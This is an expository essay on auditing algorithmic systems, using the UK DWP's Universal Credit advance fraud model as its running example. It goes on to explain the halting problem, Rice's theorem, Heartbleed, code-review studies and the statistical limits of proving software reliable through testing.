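# Auditing and Inspecting Algorithmic Systems: Accountability and the Limits of Predicting Software

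## What does it take to hold an algorithmic system to account?

An algorithmic system is software together with the data, people and procedures through which it makes or shapes decisions. Governments use such systems to choose which tax returns to examine, which travellers to search and which benefit claims to check. Companies use them to sift job applicants and approve loans. An audit is an independent assessment of a system against stated expectations, done so that others can hold someone to account. Inspection means direct examination of code, models, records or premises, whether or not it forms part of an audit. Both are hard to do well because there are too many decisions to review one by one, and because even experts often cannot predict what a program will do.

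### A request for a benefit advance

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. Since May 2022 it has used a learned model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). A learned model is a program whose decision rule comes from training on data and is stored as numbers called weights.

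DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public transparency record from December 2025, describes how the department checks requests for advances for possible fraud. The model uses data from the claim to estimate the probability of fraud. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines the advance. The employee is not told the risk score or that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in control cases so that staff do not assume every request they review is suspect.

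Suppose the model flags a 60-year-old woman's request and the employee declines it. To judge that decision, an overseer would want to know which facts in her claim raised the score and how often the model is wrong about people like her. They would also ask whether the employee had grounds for refusing apart from the score, and whether the model that scored her request was the one DWP had tested. Even with those answers, someone would still have to decide whether it is reasonable to stop a person's money because her claim resembles earlier fraudulent ones.

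DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public fairness assessment from July 2025, compared age groups with claimants aged 35 to 44. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to have their request flagged, but the flags were only 0.58 times as likely to be correct. A flag counted as correct if the employee then refused payment. Staff therefore approved a larger share of the older group's flagged requests, so the chance of going through a check that ended in approval was more than 2.8 times as high for the older group. The model flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, with no significant difference in how often the flags were correct.

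In DWP's defence, the median delay for flagged requests that staff later approve is one day, and the department says the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at finding fraud. But the savings are small. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the department's top official told MPs of about 7,000 rejected requests and less than £5 million in direct savings over three years. DWP did not clarify whether the savings exceeded what it had spent on the tool.

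Trendall notes that DWP withheld 17 fields of the transparency record, including the model's architecture and the description of its training data, because DWP said publishing them could help fraudsters. The department tested only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, age, because too few of the claimants concerned had answered its optional questions about the others. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

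### Accountability as a relation

This section uses the standard, narrow definition of accountability from Bovens (2007), a Dutch scholar of public administration, because writers on technology apply the word to almost anything desirable in an institution. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. It need not impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, usually exposes waste and leaves parliament to put pressure on the minister.

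The actor in this definition is a person or an organisation, so holding an algorithmic system to account means holding to account those who build, buy and run it. For the advances model, that means DWP, whatever the software did.

Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body scrutinising it. DWP's figure of 2.9 is a small example. It is the ratio of the fraud rate among high-risk requests to the rate in a sample that combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that means half of each, the ratio could not exceed two, even if no low-risk request were fraudulent. Presumably DWP drew the same fraction from each group, which would make the figure possible. A forum could ask DWP which method it used, while a reader of the web page can only guess.

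Being able to ask about a system is worth little if nobody is obliged to answer. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the magazine asked DWP whether it had assessed automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's suggestion, and had no reply by publication. Members of Parliament get replies, but these don't always contain the information they asked for. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) includes a question from October 2026 about how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation, and with what results for different groups. The answer was that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", with no referral figures given. The statement may well be literally true, since the advances model refers requests to a caseworker for review.

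The Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, got further. According to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the committee drew on outsiders' evidence and concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. DWP then promised to publish its analysis of bias. In the fairness assessment that followed, it agreed to retrain the model. This exchange had all of Bovens's elements, although the consequence was mild and the process slow.

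A forum can also work without transparency, but the public then cannot check its findings. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into whether the model discriminated by nationality. DWP showed it classified material, partly during a site visit. The IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says the watchdog was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". This finding does not explain away the 2.27 figure, because a model that never receives a person's nationality can still respond to facts correlated with it.

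### What there is to examine

The IMA's finding concerned the model's inputs, while the fairness assessment measured its results. People often disagree about whether a system is acceptable because they are examining different parts of it.

People most often demand to see source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built, but it would be of limited help with a system like DWP's. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that the code of a machine-learning system reveals how the system learns but not the rule it extracted from the data. That rule is in the learned model, as a list of weights that can't be read the way written rules can. DWP trained its model on the outcomes of past requests, so an examiner would also want to know how reliable those outcomes were, since the model may have learned old mistakes along with real signs of fraud.

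The software is part of a procedure that determines who receives the flag, what they know about it, and how a claimant can appeal. The procedure sits within an organisation, which decides whether to use a model at all and when to retrain it. Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, adds that the standard depends on what is being assessed. One can ask whether a credit score predicts default, whether a lender could defend its use in court, or whether it distributes credit as a society thinks right. Engineers tend to ask the first question and legislators the last, and answering one does not settle the others.

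### How examiners work

Engineers assess a program against a specification, a statement of what it is supposed to do. The strongest thing they can establish is an invariant, a fact that holds for every input and every state the program can reach. For example, an invariant of the software around DWP's model could be that no request is refused unless an employee decided to refuse it. Somebody would have to define fairness precisely enough to check before "the model treats older claimants fairly" could be an invariant.

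Static analysis means examining code without running it. It can show, for example, that a program treats amounts above some threshold differently from amounts below it, but it can also miss a great deal. Kroll and colleagues cite Heartbleed, a security flaw that went unnoticed for two years in code anyone could read. Commercial tools designed to find that type of error failed to detect it.

Dynamic testing means running the program on chosen inputs and examining what it does. A tester might submit the same request for an advance twice, changing only the date of birth, and compare the scores. Black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, is enough for this. White-box access also covers the internals, such as code, weights and intermediate calculations. A tester with it can run every black-box test and also choose better ones, for instance by finding the age at which the score jumps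 and testing on either side of it.

The timing of a check also matters. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, was approved for use on patients on the strength of its manufacturer's claims. Kroll and colleagues recount that a subtle software bug then led it to deliver unsafe doses, with six accidents and three deaths. Better checks before deployment might have caught the bug before it harmed anyone. DWP carried out its fairness assessment after deployment, by analysing a year of live requests. Such a review shows how the system works with real people, but the reviewer can't choose the cases and learns about errors only after they have affected someone.

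### Who does the auditing

Internal auditors work for the organisation whose system or conduct they are assessing. They have the best access but the least independence. DWP's analysts had the referral data that outsiders had wanted for years, but the department also chose the tests, set the thresholds and concluded that there were "minimal concerns" in the same document that reported the disparities.

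A commissioned auditor is an outsider hired by the audited party or by an authority over it. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and this problem also arises wherever laws require audits. The National Audit Office works for Parliament, and DWP cannot replace it. In a 2025 study, the office interpreted the department's figures more bluntly than the department had. It found that the model was, in effect, "over-referring" older claimants and non-UK nationals, though it also called machine learning a valuable tool against fraud.

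Uninvited auditors are journalists, academics and campaigners who investigate without the audited party's consent. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* draws on internal documents that the campaign group obtained, and reports statistically significant bias in the advances model and disparities in several pilot tools. DWP could not narrow the group's questions, but the group depended on whatever documents it could get and could not compel an explanation of them. Different kinds of auditor also build on one another's work, as when campaigners' evidence led a parliamentary committee to press for the department's own analysis to be published.

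### Three traditions

The people who now audit algorithmic systems borrowed their methods from three older fields, and each method carries assumptions from its original use.

Financial audit is the oldest form of accountability. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping and to the reign of William I, who in 1085 required the property holders of England to render a count of what they owned. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) is a modern example. The auditor must gather sufficient evidence to give reasonable assurance that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) spent its money as Parliament intended. That evidence includes DWP's estimates of fraud and error, which are based on sampling across benefits that make up 91% of the spending. Excluding the State Pension, DWP overpaid an estimated 6.0%. For the 38th year, the auditor qualified his opinion, which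 means he formally recorded a reservation. Such a long run suggests that a qualified opinion may change little by itself.

This model works because legislation specifies who is entitled to each benefit and how much they should get, so an examiner can tell whether any sampled payment was right. No statute specifies how many honest claimants a fraud model may flag for each fraudster it finds. DWP had to set its own standard, and treated a disparity as notable when the ratio between two groups fell outside 0.80 to 1.25.

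Matched-pair testing comes from field experiments on discrimination, in which researchers and civil-rights groups sent landlords and employers applicants who were alike except in race or sex, and compared how they fared. Auditors can use the method without the co-operation of the party under test, and it carries over easily to software. It provides evidence of different treatment, but Kroll and colleagues caution that analysts can learn very little from it about the cause, and little about inputs that nobody tried.

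Software assurance grew out of engineering failures. Kroll's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself shortly after launch in 1996. A subroutine in the backup copy of the software crashed while converting a number to a format too small to hold it. The active copy, running the same computation, failed the same way almost at once. The subroutine served no purpose after lift-off. Direct losses came to about $370 million, yet the inquiry spread responsibility across several functions in the project, any of which might have caught the error. The discipline's usual remedy is to settle the requirements first, build to them, and then verify that the finished system meets them.

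That remedy presupposes that someone can write the requirements down. Organisations often use machine learning where nobody can, and leave the system to find the rule. Even where a specification exists, a theorem of computer science rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program meets it. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that accountability needs agreement on who owes an account to whom and by what standard, and an actor able to give one. DWP's ability to give one is in doubt, because it can report what its model did last year but cannot say with confidence what the model will do with a request unlike any it has processed.

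Kroll's partial answer is that an overseer can tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable after the event, even when nobody could have stated the right behaviour as a rule beforehand. Choosing to use a system that is hard to predict is also conduct, and the organisation can be asked to justify it. But that justification normally includes some reason to believe that the system will behave acceptably. Accountability therefore seems to require knowledge of what software will do, and that knowledge is often unavailable.

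## Why can experts not tell what a program will do by reading it?

An expert cannot always tell what a program will do by reading its source code, even though the code, its inputs and the machine it runs on determine everything the program does. Mathematics limits what an expert can predict from the code, but this limit is narrower than legal writers sometimes suggest, and most of the difficulty has more ordinary causes.

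### The halting problem

Some programs finish and give an answer, while others run forever, for instance because they never meet the condition for leaving a loop. The halting problem asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing proved that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case.

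1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect halt-checker. It takes the text of any program and any input, and always outputs the right answer, "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use the checker to build a second program, Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program and asks the checker what that program does when its input is its own text. (There is nothing odd in this, since a word-counting program can count the words in its own source code.) If the checker outputs "stops", Contrary enters an endless loop. If the checker outputs "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
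3. Run Contrary on its own text. If the checker outputs "stops", Contrary runs for ever. If it outputs "runs for ever", Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

The argument does not depend on how the checker works, so it applies equally to a tool that reads code, a tool that runs it, and a model trained on millions of programs.

### From halting to discrimination

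In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything an overseer might want to know about a program's behaviour. Suppose a regulator wants a detector that takes the text of any lending program and always correctly determines whether the program is discriminatory. A program counts as discriminatory here if it would approve one possible applicant and refuse another who differs only in age.

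Anyone who had this detector could solve the halting problem. Given any program P and any input, they could write a lending program that runs P on that input, ignores the result, and then refuses applicants over 55 and approves everyone else. If P stops, the lending program goes on to discriminate. If P runs for ever, the lending program never makes a decision, so no two applicants get different decisions. The detector would therefore label the lending program "discriminatory" exactly when P stops. That would make it a perfect halt-checker, which cannot exist, so the detector cannot exist either.

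Under Rice's theorem, no general procedure can determine whether a program has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text. A simple search shows whether the code mentions the applicant's date of birth, but no general procedure can determine whether the date of birth ever changes a decision. Computer Things' *Turing kicked us out of Heaven* (2023), an essay for programmers, adds that, as another consequence, no tool can check for every pair of programs whether they give identical results on every input. An agency that has rewritten its software therefore can't rely on a general tool to confirm that its results are unchanged.

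### How hard a tiny program can be

The programs in these proofs are contrived, but a mathematical game called the busy beaver shows that small programs can be hard to predict in practice too. The game uses Turing machines, a very simple model of a computer in which a head moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding 0 or 1. For each state of the machine and each symbol under the head, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The table of a five-state machine has just ten entries.

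Some five-state machines started on a tape of zeros eventually stop, and others run forever. S(5) is the largest number of steps taken by any that stop. Anyone who knows S(5) can find out whether a given five-state machine started this way will stop, because one still running after S(5) steps never will.

The Busy Beaver values for machines with one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could prove that this was the longest run of any five-state machine that stops. Allen Brady, who had proved the four-state value, predicted in 1990 that nobody ever would. An online collaboration, made up mostly of people with no academic post, completed the proof in 2024. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the proof covers 181,385,789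 machines, reduced from more than 16 trillion by a method of enumeration. They used Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

The collaborators wrote many partial methods, each able to settle a large family of machines. None of these methods worked on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these starts repeating a pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps of apparent chaos, which is more than any computer could run.

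Slightly larger machines can encode hard mathematical problems. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Programmers have built a 25-state machine that tries the even numbers in turn and stops only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Predicting whether it will stop requires settling the conjecture. Blanchard and colleagues also list six-state machines and believe that whether these stop depends on hard mathematics.

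### What the theorems leave open

Brady's prediction failed because undecidability rules out a method that works for every program, but doesn't put any particular program beyond analysis. The collaboration settled every five-state machine without a universal method. Likewise, anyone who reads an instruction to refuse applicants over 55 can see that it discriminates by age.

Rice's theorem also allows a tool that is right whenever it answers, as long as it sometimes outputs "don't know". A regulator could approve only the programs that such a tool clears. The regulator would then reject some harmless programs, and developers would have to write in a style that the tool can analyse. Many programming languages already impose this kind of discipline to catch simple mistakes, such as adding a number to a piece of text.

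Real computers have finite memory, which removes the theoretical obstacle. A machine with finitely many possible states must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. But one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits, so nobody can check them all. Time limits don't help much either. Computer Things gives the example of a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. Capping the search guarantees that the program stops, but it then tests the conjecture only up to the cap. Similarly, a guarantee that a lending program will respond within a second is no evidence that the response will be fair.

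Restricting how a program is written helps far more. For example, a scorecard might award points for income, debts and age, and approve anyone who reaches 100. It always stops, and an examiner can read its effects from the table of points. If age can add or remove at most 15 points, it can change the outcome only for applicants whose other points put them within 15 of the threshold. Engineers can also prove properties of much larger programs if they design those programs to make the proofs possible.

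These distinctions matter for a well-known legal argument. *Trust But Verify* (Desai and Kroll, 2017) argues that calls for algorithmic transparency misunderstand the technology, partly because there are provable limits on testing and analysing algorithms. This argument works well against the idea of a machine that could vet any code companies submit. It also has some force when a developer wants to evade a known checker, because every checker that always gives an answer is wrong about some program, and the developer can look for one.

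The argument is much weaker as an objection to inspecting one particular program. DWP has not published the architecture of its advances model, but the usual kinds of learned model compute a score through a fixed sequence of arithmetic, so they always stop. If DWP's experts can't say how the model will treat an unusual claim from a 60-year-old, Turing's theorem is not the reason. Desai and Kroll themselves want developers to build software that others can check, which would be pointless if the theorems made it impossible to check any program.

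### Ordinary obstacles

Size is the most obvious obstacle. A program with thirty independent yes-or-no tests has more than a billion routes through it. Readers cope by dividing the code into parts and assuming that each part does what its name suggests, so they easily miss parts that do something else.

Large programs also outlast the people who wrote them. *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, a 2026 history of computing in cardiology, expresses doubt that anyone can explain how any commercial cardiology algorithm works, because so many people have modified each one over so many years. Its author claims to be able to fully explain only a program they wrote alone for a doctorate, after going through every borrowed function line by line.

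Most programmers don't do that with the libraries they use, which are collections of ready-made code. According to the same history, researchers use library functions with unsuitable default settings that they never took the time to understand. Installing a new version of a library can also change what a line of code does. To find out what an agency's program does, an examiner may therefore have to read a great deal of code that the agency didn't write, in the exact versions it was using at the time.

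A program's behavior can also depend on hidden state, the information it keeps from one case to the next. If a benefits program sends every hundredth request for a manual check, two identical requests can get different treatment, and nobody can tell from the code alone which was the hundredth. Time and environment have similar effects. A program that works out a claimant's age from the computer's clock may give a different answer tomorrow, and will give wrong answers if the clock is wrong. Programs that draw random samples often use the time of day as a starting value, and nobody can reproduce their results unless the programs recorded that value.

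*Can Machine Learning Provide Understanding?*, a paper on cosmologists' use of machine learning, summarises the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between three kinds of knowledge about a program. A person can know the algorithm, how the code carries it out, or how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved. Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. Source code helps most with the first two, but a claimant appealing against a refusal needs to know how the program ran in their case.

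### Two years of Heartbleed

Heartbleed, the security flaw that remained in public code for two years, involved hardly any of these complications. The flaw was a single missing check in OpenSSL, a free library that many websites use to encrypt their connections. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, explains how it worked. OpenSSL had a feature that let one computer confirm that another was still connected. The first computer sent some data and stated its length, and the second sent the same data back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever lay next to them in the other computer's memory. This might include passwords or private encryption keys. The fix discarded any message whose stated length exceeded its actual length.

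The programmer, Robin Seggelmann, said he had "missed validating a variable containing a length" (Los Angeles Times, 2014). The member of OpenSSL's core team who reviewed the change missed the error too. The code went into OpenSSL on the last day of 2011 and reached users in March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google discovered the flaw on 21 March 2014, and the security firm Codenomicon found it independently twelve days later. By then it affected between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular on the web, and at least 44 of the top 100. Durumeric and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had exploited it before the announcement on 7 April, but attempts began less than a day afterwards.

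Coverity was one of the commercial tools that missed the flaw. It had reported 151 other defects in OpenSSL, and in *Heartbleed and Static Analysis* a programming teacher describes reviewing some of them. The company behind the tool tried other settings without success, according to Synopsys' *Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis*. The main difficulty was recognising that an outsider had supplied the length, which the code did not make obvious. A human reader faces much the same problem. The line that copies the data looks normal, and the mistake is that a line that should have come before it is missing.

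Even the researchers who studied Heartbleed made this sort of mistake. Their scanner recorded a site as safe whenever the test timed out, which they estimate produced a false-negative rate of 6.5% to 10.5%.

### How much do reviewers find?

Famous failures like Heartbleed can't show how often reviewers succeed. Measuring that requires giving reviewers a program whose errors are already known. Myers (1978) did this in *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, using a program of 63 statements with 15 known errors. Teams of three experienced professionals who inspected the code found fewer than six errors on average, and those who tested the program on a computer did no better.

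In a more recent experiment, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so an agency couldn't just pick the reviewer who reported the most.

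These figures don't apply directly to an audit. An audit might have more people and time, but it would also involve far more code, and the reviewers would not know whether there was anything to find. Still, if specialists miss more than half the errors in 63 statements, one round of reading that finds no problems is weak evidence that a large program is sound.

Nobody had an interest in hiding the errors in either experiment from reviewers. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide faults on purpose. The organisers set a simple data-processing task and invite programs, written in C, that perform it while secretly doing something harmful, such as miscounting votes or leaking information. The code has to look innocent to other programmers, and ideally the fault should pass for an honest mistake if anyone notices it. The contest does not measure how often such tricks succeed, but it shows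 that skilled people can produce them on request. It also shows how little code may reveal about its author's intent. Seggelmann gave his interview partly to counter rumours that he had planted Heartbleed.

### Machines that read code

Searching software thoroughly for flaws has recently become much cheaper. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic used a new model to look for security flaws in widely used software. They gave the model a program with its source code and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once and pointed each at a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain a flaw.

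A 27-year-old flaw discovered in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The dangerous code ran only if a number was both below one limit and above another, which seemed impossible. But the computer stores such numbers in a fixed amount of space, so an extreme enough value makes the arithmetic wrap round and both comparisons come out true. A reader who treats the comparisons as ordinary arithmetic will conclude that the code is safe.

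The model also found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to handle video. The underlying mistake dated from 2003, and a revision in 2010 made it exploitable. Human reviewers had missed it since then, and so had fuzzers, tools that feed a program millions of randomly generated files and check for crashes.

The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. At these prices, an overseer with access to source code can afford a search that once needed a team of specialists. The results also weaken a common defence of established software, that many competent people have already looked at it.

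However, a search like this can show that faults exist, but not that none remain. AI models are programs, so Turing's and Rice's theorems apply to them too. This model read the code to find possible faults, but then ran the program to check whether they were real.

It also had an unusually clear target. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in the use of memory, partly because a standard tool can confirm them with near certainty. No such tool can confirm that a lending program treats older people unfairly, because someone first has to decide what counts as unfair. People also still had to check and repair what the model found. Contractors who reviewed 198 of its reports agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, but at the time of the announcement developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had discovered.

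### Why training code does not contain the rule

A simplified example shows why the code that trains a model does not reveal how the model decides. Suppose an agency's training program, which mentions no office by name, calculates the share of past requests that staff at each local office judged fraudulent. It then creates a rule that flags every new request from any office where that share was above 10%. In the agency's records, staff judged 30 of 200 requests fraudulent at the northern office, or 15%, and 10 of 200 at the southern office, or 5%. The resulting rule flags every new request from the northern office. If the two offices' records were swapped, the same code would produce a rule that flags every new request from the southern office instead.

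Reading the code is still useful because it shows that the rule depends on where people apply, that the threshold is 10%, and that the program treats past staff's judgements as correct. If northern staff were merely more suspicious, the program would use their suspicion as a reason to stop more northern claimants. But experts need the data or the finished model to find out who is affected.

In this example the finished model is a list of offices that anyone can read. A model with a dozen weights may be almost as easy to read, but large neural networks are much harder. *Stop comparing spells*, a 2026 paper on quantitative medicine, contrasts methods that break down into understandable steps with methods whose results emerge from the whole. A study of the human genome may involve enormous amounts of statistics, yet a teacher can explain it piece by piece until the whole makes sense. A deep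 neural network spreads its computation over millions of weights, with no clean intermediate steps to explain. Special methods for reading those weights recover only part of the computation.

### Is opacity a choice?

The organisation that uses a model also decided what kind of model to use. Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people create software for a purpose, and that somebody must have had reasons for deciding it was good enough for that purpose before putting it to use. An overseer can ask for those reasons and examine them, even when nobody can trace how the software reached a particular result. Kroll calls the decision to use a system without adequate reasons "malpractice". In his view, people who call such a system inscrutable are blaming a tool for the conduct of those who chose it.

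Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system. One is to study its design, including what its makers wanted, which alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. The other is to measure its inputs, outputs and effects. Neither requires an explanation of every output. Kroll thinks people overvalue such explanations, because a plausible one can make a wrong answer more convincing. He accepts that software analysis has mathematical limits, but replies that engineers can design systems to avoid them. He notes that aviation software is complex, yet its makers still give firm guarantees of safety.

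This is persuasive as an argument about responsibility. DWP chose to use machine learning for its advances model, chose the data, and could have tried a simple scorecard first. An overseer can reasonably ask whether it did, and how much fraud detection it would have lost by using one. Kroll's comparison with medicine is also apt, because the law holds doctors to a standard of care even though they often cannot foresee the result of a treatment.

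The claim that no system is "wholly inscrutable" is weaker than it seems because it relies on a broad meaning of "understand". A person may know what a model is for, why its makers chose it and how well it has performed so far, yet be unable to predict how it will treat the next unusual case. People usually mean this when they call a model a black box. Kroll shows that their complaint does not excuse the organisation, but it may still be correct.

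Using an unexplained model is also not obviously wrong. Suppose an opaque model catches more fraud than a readable scorecard and stops fewer honest claimants. An agency that insisted on the scorecard would delay payments to more innocent people in order to have a rule it could explain. Kroll allows for this case, since he says detailed knowledge of a mechanism is often unnecessary if the validation is careful enough. But the charge of malpractice then applies only where the evidence was inadequate, and somebody has to decide what counts as adequate. Medicine has long-established professional standards for this, whereas DWP had to set its own.

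A further practical difficulty, which Kroll concedes, is that the people who need information about a system's design generally don't have it. *Transparency as design publicity* takes up his argument and proposes that organisations publicly explain and justify the design of their systems, so that people can judge whether using them is acceptable. This would help, but an organisation can write a respectable justification after the fact, and one that bought its software may never have known the real reasons for the design. When nobody can read the decision rule, the strongest reason an organisation can offer is usually that the model performed well on the cases it was tested on. The strength of that reason depends on how far the results carry over to untested cases.

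## How much can testing establish?

The value of a good test result depends on how the testers chose the cases and on how rare a failure must be before it stops mattering.

### Too many cases to try

Suppose a benefit form has 40 yes-or-no questions. The answers can combine in 2<sup>40</sup> ways, or about 1.1 trillion, and a computer testing 1,000 combinations a second would need roughly 35 years to try them all. A thousand such computers could finish in under two weeks, but ten more questions would push the time back above 35 years. Real forms also ask for dates and sums of money, which add many more combinations. To tell whether the program passed each test, the tester also has to know the right answer for that case.

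Testing one input for each route through the program, instead of every input, doesn't help much. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, consider a program of 1,000 lines with a yes-or-no branch every ten lines. Each of its hundred branches doubles the number of routes, so there are about 10<sup>30</sup>. At one route a second, testing them all would take about three trillion times the age of the universe. This is a worst case, since branches in real programs often depend on one another and many routes can never occur. But 1,000 lines is very short for a modern program. Even a test of every route could miss faults, because one route may handle some inputs correctly and others wrongly. In Heartbleed, for example, messages that stated their length correctly took the same route as messages that overstated it.

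Symons and Horner use this growth to argue that software verification, determining whether a program meets its specification, has no general solution. They require a general method to finish in finite time, with a workload that doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the program. Testing every route fails the second requirement, however fast the computer is. Proof-based methods sometimes avoid exponential growth. Model checkers, which work systematically through a system's possible states, have verified circuits with at least 10<sup>50</sup> states.

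Symons and Horner also use mathematical logic to argue against a general method of proof. The basic axioms of arithmetic are true of infinitely many mathematical structures, and Symons and Horner hold that a verifier would have to compare the program with each one, which would take forever. This step is doubtful, because a proof from the axioms covers all of those structures at once. Their conclusion is still correct, since it follows from the theorems of Turing and Rice. The number of routes through a program matters more in practice, because it means testers can only sample what any program of ordinary size does.

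### What a clean run of tests is worth

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets in use, and a tester draws n cases independently and at random from the same population. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5%:

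(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests would have been less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 tests without a failure, the limit is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%.

An agency would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that its software mishandles fewer than one request in 10,000. At that rate, DWP would still mishandle about 140 of its 1.4 million advances a year. The limit also applies separately to each group of people, so if only 300 of the 30,000 tests involve claimants over 55, the failure rate among them could still be as high as 1%.

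Some systems need to be far more reliable than this. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. If n counts hours instead of tests, showing this with the 3/n limit would take three billion hours of running without failure, or about 340,000 years.

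NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

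Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. They would have to watch it run for a billion hours before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more. Anyone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million must have believed nearly as much before the test began.

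### Ways around the limit

As developers test a program and fix its faults, each repair tends to take longer and achieve less than the one before, because testing usually reveals the common faults first. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to six experimental programs and projected it forward. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

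Engineers have also tried having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested the assumption of independence with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Proving that three particular versions almost never fail together would take about as much testing as proving that a single program almost never fails.

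A developer's good record adds only a little confidence. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a method that has succeeded on all ten previous projects an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the next. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, which is far higher than one in a billion.

These results are less discouraging for a benefits office than for an aircraft maker. A flight-control program may receive ten inputs a second, so testing it in real time on one flight's worth of inputs takes almost as long as the flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would reach even their target. A program that scores benefit claims is closer to the second case, because a tester can run a year's claims through it overnight.

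In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. But they say the remaining doubt then shifts to the test equipment, including whatever decides whether each answer is right. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because what testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence available.

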